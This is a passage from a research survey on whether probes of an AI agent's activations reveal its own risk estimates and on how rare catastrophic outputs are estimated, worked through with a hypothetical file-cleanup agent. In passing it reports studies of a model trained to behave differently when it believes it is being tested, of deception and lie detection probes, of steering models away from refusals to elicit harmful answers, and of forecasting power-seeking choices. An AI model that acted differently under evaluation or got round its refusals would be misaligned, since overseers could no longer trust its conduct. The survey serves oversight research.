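*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to expect this problem with outcomes in particular. A model's own computation determines whether it refuses a question, so its activations must encode that decision somewhere. Whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model "need not represent" it. The harm from deleting a file depends on the world too, so an agent may not represent that either.

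### Baselines that see only the input

The easiest check is to train a second predictor on the input alone, without the agent's activations. If a feature of the input such as file size predicts harm as well as the activations do, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the agent made its own estimate of the risk.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) applies this check to probes that predict whether a model's code will work. Prompt length alone predicted success better than chance, so the researchers subtracted the part of each of the 2,560 activation entries that prompt length explained linearly, then trained a probe on what remained. Doing the same with file size in the cleanup example would leave no signal for the probe to use.

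Simple baselines can be hard to beat. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, activations improved predictions of correctness by about 3 percentage points or less over the best text baseline, which was within the noise, and did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions. They were much more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up, where they added 7.4 points over a method that weights words by how often they occur.

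*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares right and wrong answers to the same question, so the question's difficulty cannot explain the result. Before the answer appeared, a probe identified the right attempt in 71% of 237 pairs. A word-frequency method applied to the same 48 tokens scored 76%, so the text already contained as much useful information as the probe could extract from the model's activations.

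If a probe fails to beat a strong baseline that uses only the agent's input, the overseer can forecast without the activations, but the agent might still have its own estimate. The agent forms its estimate from that input, so a capable enough reader of the same input could reproduce it. For example, the agent might work out from a long log that nobody has copied a file. A word-frequency method would probably miss this, but another language model might not. If a probe beats a simple baseline of that kind, the network has probably processed the input in some useful way.

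### Random labels

A probe with many adjustable weights might also succeed by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a *control task*, each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, and the researcher trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe should have to memorise them. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

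For the cleanup agent, a researcher could randomly label each file extension "harmful" or "harmless". If a probe got 85% of the real labels right and 80% of the random ones, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and much of its success could come from memorisation.

High selectivity is not enough to show that an agent's activations encode a risk estimate, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, treats it as a sign that activations encode the probed property. The file-size probe would be highly selective, because file size predicts harm but not random labels.

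*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a stricter control. Its probes predict success from activations at different positions in a text, and some positions have higher success rates than others. For the control probes, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other connection between activations and labels. On average, the real probes' AUROCs were 0.284 higher than the control probes' for one model and 0.263 higher for another, so the real probes were detecting more than position.

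The equivalent for the cleanup agent is to shuffle the harm labels among the large files, and separately among the small ones. A control probe trained on these labels would still have an AUROC of 0.75, the same as the real probe, which would show that the real probe relies on file size. But a researcher would only know to shuffle the labels this way if they already suspected file size.

Random labels are also an imperfect test of the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers swapped the trained network for one with random weights, so the score depends on the network as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the best strategy for such a task is pure memorisation, quite unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb.

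### New situations

A researcher can also train the probe on file deletions and test it on emails or trades. File size doesn't affect whether an email will offend someone, so a probe that relied on size should fail this test.

A probe that succeeds across varied tasks is unlikely to rely on a narrow shortcut, but it could still rely on a broad one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applied probes trained to separate true from false statements in plain text to statements in a chat format. The probes still ranked true statements above false ones, with AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.99 for two models. But the paper warns that they may track how coherent or likely a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it. Similarly, a risk probe might transfer because it detects language typical of accident reports.

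A probe's failure to transfer between kinds of risk is also ambiguous, because the agent might have good estimates of both financial risk and the risk of losing data but encode them along different directions.

### The same risk from different causes

Neuroscientists have worked on this problem for longer, because they cannot ask an animal what its neural activity represents. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) divides their field's research into two approaches.

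In the *correlational* approach, researchers take a stand-in for uncertainty and search for brain activity that varies with it. In one study, people in a scanner judged the centre of a cloud of dots. The researchers used the spread of the dots as the stand-in, tested every part of the brain, and found that activity in the early visual cortex rose with the spread.

In the *code-driven* approach, researchers start with a theory of how neurons represent the quantity being judged and derive the uncertainty from it. In one experiment, people judged the angle of a faint striped pattern. The researchers modelled how the visual cortex responds to each angle, then used Bayes' rule to calculate which angles could have produced the activity on each trial. They used the spread of those angles as their measure of the brain's uncertainty, and this spread correlated with how unsure people said they were.

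Most risk probes are correlational, meaning they use real outcomes as a stand-in for the agent's own estimate. A code-driven approach starts from an assumption about how the estimate is encoded. For example, the decoding of reward distributions from mouse dopamine neurons assumed that each neuron's prediction was an expectile. For the cleanup agent, a code-driven researcher could train a probe to decode what kind of file the agent takes something to be, such as a cache or the only copy of someone's thesis, and treat the spread of the decoded probabilities as the agent's uncertainty. This probe is not trained on harm labels, so it cannot learn to forecast harm. However, a wide spread might come from a poor probe rather than an unsure agent.

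Walker and colleagues judge both approaches by four criteria, which carry over to the cleanup agent:

- *Sensitivity:* the readout changes when the risk changes.
- *Specificity:* it still does so when the researcher holds another fact fixed, such as file size.
- *Invariance:* it stays the same when irrelevant facts change and the risk does not.
- *Functionality:* it is related to what the agent does.

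The file-size probe is sensitive but not specific. Contrast is the standard example of this problem in vision. People find it harder to judge the angle of a faint pattern, so neurons that only encode contrast can appear to encode uncertainty.

A more demanding test is to hold the entire input fixed and check whether the readout still predicts behaviour. This works in animals because their neurons respond slightly differently to the same input each time. A language model that writes out sampled reasoning also varies between runs, so a researcher could give an agent the same cleanup task 100 times and test whether the readout just before the decision predicts which runs end in a deletion. The file-size readout would be the same in every run, so it could not predict which ones do.

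A readout can also be accurate on average but poor for single decisions. *Investigating the representation of uncertainty in neuronal circuits* (Dehaene, Coen-Cagli and Pouget, 2021) simulated how a barn owl locates a sound. Several features of the simulated neurons, such as how broadly each neuron responded to different locations, tracked uncertainty when averaged over many trials. None of these features gave an accurate estimate on a single trial, because an accurate estimate required the activity of the whole population. So an overseer should not assume that a direction which separates dangerous tasks from safe ones can also rank two decisions within one task.

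Lippl, Gerraty and colleagues (2024), in *Source Invariance and Probabilistic Transfer*, argue that holding the input fixed isn't enough. Even at constant contrast, the brain's estimate of the contrast may vary from trial to trial, and the neurons might encode that estimate. They propose testing for *source invariance*, meaning that the same level of uncertainty produces the same activity whatever its cause. For instance, someone crossing a road may be unsure of a car's speed because of rain or darkness. Neurons that encode that uncertainty should respond alike in both cases if the uncertainty is equal, and it should be hard to tell the cause from their activity.

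A researcher could test the cleanup agent by making harm depend on file size in one set of tasks, on missing backups in another, and on how recently somebody opened the file in a third. Each set would include deletions with a 1% and a 20% chance of harm. A probe trained on one set should give the right readouts on the other two. The mouse experiment was a simple version of this test. It used two odours for each reward distribution, and the direction for spread held across odours.

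Lippl and colleagues add that the activity should concern something specific, not general uncertainty. When an agent is choosing between a risky deletion and a safe one, the readout should be different for each. If both readouts are high, the probe may be detecting that something in the prompt sounds dangerous.

### Interventions that change choices

None of these tests shows that an agent uses its estimate. To find out, researchers can change the activations and see whether the agent's choices change as they should.

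*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* has one of the clearest experiments of this kind. Gemma 3 27B answered multiple-choice questions that included an option to decline. The researchers chose 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 on which that preference was weak, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. They used only questions the model got right, so this direction could not just separate right answers from wrong ones. They then used it to steer the model on 500 other questions. The model declined 66.5% of the time under the strongest steering towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%, as expected if it was now attempting questions it knew less about.

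This is strong evidence that the direction influences whether the model answers, but weaker evidence that it represents a chance of being right. The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model turns confidence into decisions. But their measure of confidence includes the probability of the option to decline, and the model declines when that option is the most probable. A direction that only made the model more willing to answer could therefore give much the same result.

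Varying the stakes would help separate an agent's risk estimate from its general willingness to act. Suppose deleting a file gains 1 point if it is harmless and loses 9 if it is not. Deletion then has a positive expected gain if the chance of harm is below 10%. If harm loses only 1 point, that threshold rises to 50%. Raising the agent's estimate from 5% to 15% should stop it deleting the file when the possible loss is 9 points, but not when it is 1. A direction that made the agent generally reluctant to act would probably reduce deletions in both cases.

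Lippl and colleagues propose a related test, *probabilistic transfer*, that doesn't require editing activations. They argue that almost any sensible behaviour on a single task fits some combination of probabilities and preferences. An agent that spares large files might be calculating expected losses or following a rule about large files. In their test, the researcher infers from one task which probabilities the agent would have to hold, then changes the rewards and uses those probabilities to predict its behaviour on a second task.

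The cleanup agent's penalty for harm could rise from 9 to 99, which lowers the break-even probability of harm from 10% to 1%. The agent would learn about the new penalty only from files that are certainly harmless or certainly harmful. Those files require the same decisions under both penalties, so the agent can't learn a new rule for the cases in between from them. The researcher would then offer it a file with a 5% chance of harm. Deleting this file gains 0.5 on average under the old penalty and loses 4 under the new one. An agent that combines a probability with the penalty should stop deleting such files straight away, while an agent with a fixed rule about size should keep deleting them.

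A network designed to output probabilities may not use them as probabilities. Lippl and colleagues cite variational auto-encoders, networks that represent each input as a probability distribution over hidden variables. Engineers can replace this distribution with other ways of preventing overfitting and get comparable performance, so the distribution may never have served as a representation of uncertainty.

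An agent's own estimate of each action's risk should affect which action it picks. Steering along the value axis changes how readily a model backtracks, but Jiang and colleagues also report that raising the value of one option in the user's message did not make the model pick that option more often. They take this to mean that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own progress rather than how desirable each option is.

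An agent may be using an estimate even if an intervention on it fails. *Refit the Probe* (2026) warns in its subtitle that removing a single direction "is not a necessity test". The network may hold the same information elsewhere, so researchers should train a new probe after removing a direction to check whether the information is gone.

### Agents that have been misled

A competent agent's estimate will usually be close to the true risk, so a readout that tracks one will also seem to track the other. Researchers can tell which one it tracks by giving the agent a false belief that makes its estimate differ from the true risk.

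The same problem affects probes for truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if a model answers truthfully in all the training examples, a probe cannot distinguish the truth from the model's answer. Probes trained this way still tracked the truth in the middle layers when the model had a reason to deceive, but their readings flipped in later layers. The paper recommends training on both honest and deceptive examples where labels exist, and applying one fixed direction in every condition before concluding that the model's representation has changed.

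The easiest way to mislead the cleanup agent is to lie in the prompt, for example by telling it that a folder has nightly backups when it has none. The true risk stays at 20%, but the agent's estimate should fall. The file-size probe would stay at 20% and so misstate the agent's estimate. A probe trained on varied, honest prompts might have learned to associate the word "backup" with low risk, in which case its forecast would fall too, even if the agent had made no estimate.

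Misleading the agent through training is a better test. A researcher could train one copy of the agent on documents that describe .dat files as temporary, and another on documents that call them irreplaceable. Both copies would then get the same prompt about the same file, with the same true risk, so any difference in the readout would have to come from the training. A third copy, trained on unrelated documents, would show how much the readout drifts after any extra training. The researcher would still need an intervention, because the probe might be calculating a risk from the agent's belief that the file is irreplaceable, even if the agent never calculates one itself.

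Training a model on invented documents can change an internal readout. Jiang and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained on fabricated documents about "Wood Labs", a company that supposedly tests AI systems. Those researchers had also trained the model to behave differently during tests. Before this training, the value readout was nearly the same for prompts that mentioned Wood Labs and ordinary deployment prompts. Afterwards, it was about 0.7 standard deviations higher for the Wood Labs prompts.

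The researcher must also check that the false belief took hold. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which tests deception probes, accepts several kinds of evidence that a model believes something, including good performance on training data that the model could predict well only by absorbing the belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns against assuming that a belief carries over from one prompt to another. In its experiments, telling a model that it was a different model appeared to genuinely change what it believed about itself.

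For studying risk estimates, the most useful cases are those where the agent is sincerely wrong, because they show whether the probe tracks the agent's estimate or the actual risk. Some common methods remove these cases. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer it gives in all five samples when it has no reason to lie, then discards questions where this answer is wrong. That makes sense for studying lies, where the aim is to test whether a probe can recover something the model knows.

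### When an agent doesn't act on what a probe decodes

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what probes could decode from an agent with what the agent then did. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. It received the full grid as text before every move. The study covers 3,194 decisions.

The researchers trained probes to decode the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again at the end of the reasoning. On situations that the probes had not been trained on, accuracy fell:

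| What the probe decoded | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position (chance: 2.6%) | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

To compare these beliefs with the agent's actions, they needed to know what the agent wanted, so they used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers how much an agent values each situation from the choices it makes. The *belief-action gap* is the expected value the agent loses by not taking the best action given its decoded belief. Suppose the probe assigns a 70% chance to a position where going left is worth 10 and going right is worth nothing, and a 30% chance to a position where the reverse is true. Going left is worth 7 on average and going right is worth 3. If the agent goes right, the gap is 4.

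Reasoning brought the agent's actions closer to its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became vaguer. The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers made the agent choose without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the better decisions did not come from more precise beliefs about the grid.

The size of the gap is uncertain because the inferred values predict the agent's moves poorly. They got only 29.2% of moves right before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. Some of the apparent gap may come from misjudging the agent's preferences. The values before and after reasoning also come from separate models, so their scales may not match exactly.

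In a separate grid with four rooms, the researchers fitted the same kind of value model to a perfect planner's moves instead of the agent's own, and the model's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The agent's activations might contain a nearly perfect ranking of moves that the agent fails to follow. Alternatively, the activations might only identify each square, while the fitted model learns from the planner which squares are good.

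The agent's own reports are more direct evidence. In three cases where it walked into a wall, the researchers asked whether the way was blocked, and it correctly answered that it was. Three cases are very few, and the agent answered in a separate run, so it may have worked out something it had not considered when it moved. The researchers also looked at 682 points where the agent's preferred move changed during its reasoning. The accuracy of its reported beliefs changed at only 14 of them, so its changes of mind rarely came from correcting a mistake about the grid.

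Finally, they tested what could change the agent's choice. Adding a sentence to its reasoning that endorsed its second-favourite move always made it switch if it had given its favourite a probability below 70%. When that probability was above 95%, it still switched 62.5% of the time. A probe on the last 12 tokens of reasoning could predict how decided the agent was, with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a baseline based on length. But adding a direction for a particular move to the activations at those tokens produced that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction did. Okcu and colleagues note that other edits might have worked.

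The grid has no chance events, so these probes decoded beliefs about the present rather than estimates of risk. The results still matter for an overseer with a risk readout. If the readout doesn't drive behaviour, the overseer can't rely on a high value to predict that the agent will hold back, or use a low value to explain why it went ahead. The readout might still work as an alarm if it forecasts harm better than the input text does. It could also show what to fix. An agent that walks into walls it can identify will gain little from a better description of them, and may need training to use the information it already has.

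### Which tests the main studies pass

The table covers the main candidates for an internal estimate of success or spread, with the mouse experiment and the grid-world beliefs for comparison. It omits random labels because a probe that works in new situations is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising. A dash means the study gives no direct evidence.

| Study | Beats simple input baselines | Works in new situations | Same format for different causes | Changes choices as an estimate should | Follows the agent when it is wrong |
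|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: value neurons | Narrowly | Yes | – | Unclear | – |
| Jiang and colleagues: value axis | – | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Piskorz and colleagues: quantile probe | Unclear | Partly | – | – | Partly |
| *Causal Evidence*: confidence direction | Mostly | New questions only | – | Mostly | Partly |
| Okcu and colleagues: grid position | No | New positions only | – | – | – |
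| Lowet and colleagues: spread of rewards in mice | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear | – |

The quantile probe gets partial credit in the last column because its labels were the model's own sampled answers rather than real outcomes, so training didn't directly reward it for forecasting the world. Other researchers could easily take the same precaution, but it doesn't fully solve the problem. If the cleanup agent tends to spare large files, a probe trained on the agent's choices could learn to predict them from file size without finding any estimate of risk.

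The value axis partly meets that standard because its readout followed word preferences the models had learned, but a preference is not a mistaken belief.

The best evidence that a model uses one of these directions is for the confidence direction, but that direction concerns whether to answer a quiz question. None of the network studies in the table kept the level of risk the same while varying its cause. Nor did any give an agent a false belief about a danger and check whether both the readout and the agent's choices followed that belief. Until researchers run those two experiments, an overseer should treat a risk readout as the probe's forecast from the agent's activations, which may or may not reflect an estimate the agent itself has made.

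## Rare and severe outcomes

An overseer has to compare a risk readout with what happens to find out whether it is accurate. This is true whether the readout reflects the agent's own estimate or only the probe's forecast. Common failures soon provide enough cases for a comparison, but an overseer may never see enough of the rare disasters that matter more.

### Counting rare events

An event with a 1% chance of happening in each trial has a 37% chance of never happening in 100 trials, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is 0.37. So if the cleanup agent has deleted 100 files without harm, the risk per deletion could easily be 1%. After n trials without a failure, a common rule puts the upper limit on the risk at about 3/n, since a risk that high would produce n successes in a row only 5% of the time. That limit is 3% after 100 harmless deletions, and lowering it to one in a million would take three million harmless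 deletions.

Measuring a small risk also takes many trials. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (2025) gives the standard formula. For an event with probability p, the standard error of an estimate from n trials, as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(np)). Estimating a 0.1% risk to within 20% (one standard error) therefore takes about 25,000 trials, of which about 25 would end in harm.

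Severity can be harder to measure than frequency. If 99% of disasters cause a loss of 100 and 1% cause a loss of 100,000, the average loss is 1,099. Someone who has seen ten disasters has about a 90% chance of having seen only the small kind, in which case they would estimate the average at 100. An error like that carries over into estimates of CVaR.

Small risks add up when agents act often. If agents take a million actions a day and each action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, they will cause about one disaster a day, and no realistic test would have revealed the risk.

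### Mostly false alarms

Suppose the cleanup agent plans 100,000 deletions, 100 of which would destroy something important. A detector that catches 90% of the dangerous deletions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones would give 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so under 2% of its alarms would be correct.

This problem does not show up in the AUROC, which does not depend on how common dangerous deletions are. This detector's AUROC is 0.925, higher than that of most probes in earlier sections, and would be the same if half the deletions were dangerous.

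The detector could still be useful, because a person who reviewed only the flagged deletions would look at about 5% of all deletions and could stop 90 of the 100 disasters. But blocking every flagged deletion would stop about 55 harmless ones for each harmful one. To make half the alarms correct, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.09%, and measuring a rate that low to within 20% would take about 28,000 safe cases.

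### Calibration in the tail

A probe can be well calibrated on average and still miss rare dangers. Suppose it assigns a 0.1% risk to each of 10,000 deletions, but the true risk is 0.05% for 9,990 of them and 50% for the other ten. About ten deletions should end in harm, which matches the probe's estimate, so the probe looks perfectly calibrated. But half of the expected harm comes from the ten high-risk deletions, which the readout doesn't distinguish from the rest.

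A probe can also seem well calibrated because the risks it estimates are all small. If the true risk is always 0.1% and the probe always gives zero, its average calibration error is only 0.1 percentage points. Researchers tested the quantile probe for numerical forecasts by measuring its coverage of the middle of the distribution, which is no better as a test of the tail.

Researchers should check calibration separately among the highest readouts, on a logarithmic scale. They should also report how many real disasters each comparison includes, because agreement based on two or three is weak evidence.

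### Why training may leave the tail vague

Mistakes about rare events add little to a network's training loss. If an event has a true probability of one in 10,000, forecasting one in 100,000 raises the expected log loss by 0.00014. Forecasting 51% for an event with an even chance raises it by 0.00020. Training therefore puts less pressure on the network to correct a tenfold error about the rare event than a one-point error about the common one, and the network's capacity and data are limited.

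Ordinary training can also miss a dangerous event entirely, leaving a model that takes no account of it, as Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. A severe loss does affect an agent that learns from reward if the agent experiences it. Even then, an agent that learns averages doesn't need to store the probability of that loss separately, and a distributional agent may have too few quantiles to represent it.

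Training a probe is limited by the same shortage of examples. Ideally, the probe would estimate the probability that an agent partway through a task eventually causes the disaster, given everything so far. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers this quantity for language models. Calculating it exactly requires summing over every possible continuation, and GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ continuations of ten tokens. Learning it from examples is also hard, because a one-in-a-million event provides only about one positive example per million runs.

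### Making the rare event common

*Importance sampling* avoids the wait. A researcher changes the model so that the event happens often, counts how often it happens, and corrects for the change. If x is one run, p(x) its probability under the original model and q(x) its probability under the changed one, the estimate is the average, over runs of the changed model, of

(p(x) / q(x)) × (1 if the event happened, 0 if not)

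For example, suppose the original model causes a certain harm in 0.1% of runs and the changed model causes it in 50%. In the ideal case, the change makes every harmful run 500 times as likely, so each one counts as 1/500 of a run. The estimate is 0.5 × 1/500 = 0.1%, which matches the original model's rate. Reaching a standard error of 20% of the true rate takes 25 runs instead of 25,000.

The changed model may find only some of the ways the event can happen. If two kinds of mistake each cause harm in 0.05% of runs, and the changed model makes almost only the first kind, most estimates will be close to 0.05%. The estimates will agree with one another and give no sign that they miss half of the risk.

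In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used steering to create the changed model. They started with 313 harmful requests that safety-trained models usually refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always picked the most likely token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

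They then steered each model away from refusing, which made harmful answers more common, and reweighted the results. To keep the changed model close to the original, they could also mix the two models' token probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000.

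Rewording a request could greatly change the risk. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was 0.00001%, but it was 28% for the most dangerous of 25 paraphrases. The lowest estimates are far too small to confirm with 10,000 ordinary samples, so their exact values deserve little trust, but the high ones were easy to check. An overseer with an accurate risk estimate for one prompt may still know almost nothing about the risk of a slightly different one.

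Yang and colleagues changed the model's weights instead, which lets them reach much rarer events. They train the model to raise a *surrogate*, a score that gives useful feedback before the event has happened. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, the surrogate might be the probability of typing a delete command. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the original, and becomes stronger when the importance weights p(x)/q(x) vary too much.

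The tests covered GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. Each event had an independently estimated reference probability. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in ten million, the method needed 128 samples per estimate after training. On average, 95% of repeated estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the reference. This is accurate enough to distinguish a one-in-a-billion risk from a one-in-a-million risk, though the error would be large for a common event.

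The surrogate has to cover every important way the event can happen. If it leaves out a dangerous route, the search can miss most of the risk, whereas including some harmless runs only wastes samples. For instance, an agent might lose data by overwriting files, and a surrogate based on delete commands would not direct the search toward those runs.

The randomness can also come from the inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) varies the details of school maths problems and learns which combinations tend to cause mistakes. For models that fail on 0.1% to 0.01% of problems, its estimates have a relative standard error of about 1%. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million to 100 million problems for the same precision. The method works because mistakes are concentrated in a small set of inputs, and would help less if they were scattered at random.

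### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling requires finding examples of the rare event. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether a model's activations could be used to estimate the event's probability without any examples. They fed random text, such as strings of code or Spanish words, to small transformers with one, two or four layers, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They used tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured with about 4.3 billion samples, but they allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

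Their main activation method, *quadratic logit decomposition*, has four steps:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the activations just before the output layer.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Pair every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial activations.
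4. Calculate what share of them would produce the token.

For example, two conditions might each hold one time in 1,000 and together cause a disaster. In 10,000 trials, each would appear about ten times. If they are independent, there is only about a 1% chance of seeing both at once, but multiplying their frequencies still gives an estimate of about one in a million. If they are not independent, that estimate can be badly wrong. A power cut might stop a server and its backup together, which would make the real risk much higher than estimated.

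Wu and Hilton compared this method with two kinds of importance sampling. One raised the probability of helpful input tokens separately at each position, and the other changed one token at a time in a guided random walk. They also tried a simple baseline that assumed the gap between the target token's score and the highest score followed a bell curve. The table shows the typical error factor for each method, calculated from its average squared error on a logarithmic scale. A value of 5 means an estimate was typically too high or too low by a factor of five.

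| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Bell curve | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Importance sampling gave more accurate estimates than extrapolation from activations, which got worse in the larger models. Extrapolation remained less accurate even with many more samples, which suggests that the two parts into which it splits the activations are not really independent, as the method assumes they are.

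These figures also somewhat overstate how well the methods would work in practice. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted each one's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would know in real use.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) removed the adjustment. Importance sampling then often estimated exactly zero for the rarest tokens, because it had found no input that produced them. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

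One method, a form of *multilevel splitting*, breaks a rare event into several more common ones. It starts with activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then copies these and varies the copies at random, rejecting any change that would drop them below the cutoff for that round, and repeats the process with a stricter cutoff. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six rounds, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

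The best method depended on how much overestimates and underestimates each mattered. When they mattered about equally, splitting did best in the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied in the two-layer model. When underestimates mattered much more, the older activation method did better because it tended to overestimate. An overseer worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer that bias if the false alarms are tolerable.

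Both activation methods can generate activations that no real text would produce and count them as dangerous, a problem that would also affect a risk probe. The reference values are uncertain too. An estimated probability of one in a billion is based on only about four events in 4.3 billion samples, so its standard error is 48% of the estimate.

Activations can also guide a search for rare events rather than replace it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses them to measure a run's progress towards the rare event. In one set of tests, the average estimates of the event's probability ranged from about 0.5 to 1.3 in 10,000, depending on the layer and settings.

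Wu and colleagues estimated the probabilities of rare events without sampling. They started with a known distribution of inputs and approximated how each layer transforms it, tracking the average activations, how pairs of activations vary together, and some more complex patterns. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this took about as much computation as running 5,700 samples. The typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which 5,700 samples would nearly always miss. But these networks had random weights. The method has good guarantees only for such networks, and extending it to trained ones is an open problem.

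Outsiders usually can't see the activations of the most capable models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied multilevel splitting to prompts instead, so they only needed to see the responses. They estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. The results varied substantially with the artificial distribution of prompts, and the researchers warn against treating them as rates in ordinary use.

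### Forecasting from the worst cases so far

Another approach is to extrapolate from the most dangerous cases in a small test using *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Engineers use this theory to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) applied it to language models.

One forecasting method first calculates, for each test query, the probability p that the model responds in a particular harmful way. Even when p is tiny, it is more informative than a record of whether one response was harmful. The method converts each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest p in a larger set of queries.

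For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing harm, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. With ten times as many queries, the exponent shrank by a third, and the straight line continues that pattern. For the worst of 10,000 queries, the exponent is about −2.7, or a probability of 0.2%. For the worst of 100,000, it is about −1.8, or 1.7%. A test of 1,000 queries would probably have produced no harmful response.

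Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, and mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

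They also forecast how often a model would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under different instructions. When no instruction in the test set had made the model choose the misaligned action, the forecasts were off by an average factor of about 11, while the simpler method was off by a factor of more than 10,000.

These forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, an assumption a determined attacker would deliberately violate. They also rest on only ten data points, and the deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Forecasting a billion queries from 1,000 would require extending the line far beyond the range anyone has checked.

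### From a model's behaviour to its beliefs

All of these methods estimate how often a model does something, which is different from the model's internal estimate of how likely something is. Suppose the cleanup agent has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting a certain folder. That probability could be the same whether the agent represents the folder as irreplaceable and deletes it only when an unlikely token is sampled, or represents it as worthless and nearly always skips it to save time.

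A model's rare outputs are evidence about its beliefs when those outputs are predictions. Some agents plan by generating descriptions of what would happen after each action. If one description in 100,000 ends with the agent discovering that a backup was empty, its predictions imply a 0.001% risk of that outcome, even if no activation stores that number. Importance sampling could estimate this risk without requiring millions of descriptions.

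The overseer would still need to check that the agent relies on these predictions when it chooses, and that they reflect what it expects rather than what people like to write about. People are more likely to write about a failed backup than a successful one, which could skew the predictions. The sampling temperature affects them too, as it does the quantile probe's intervals.

Multiplying the probability that an agent takes an action by the probability that the action causes harm also gives an estimate of risk. If the agent deletes an important-looking folder in one run out of 10,000, and such a deletion causes harm 20% of the time, the risk of harm from these deletions is one in 50,000 per run. Rare-output methods can estimate how often the agent deletes the folder, but how often deletion causes harm depends on the world, so an accurate risk readout would have to supply that estimate.

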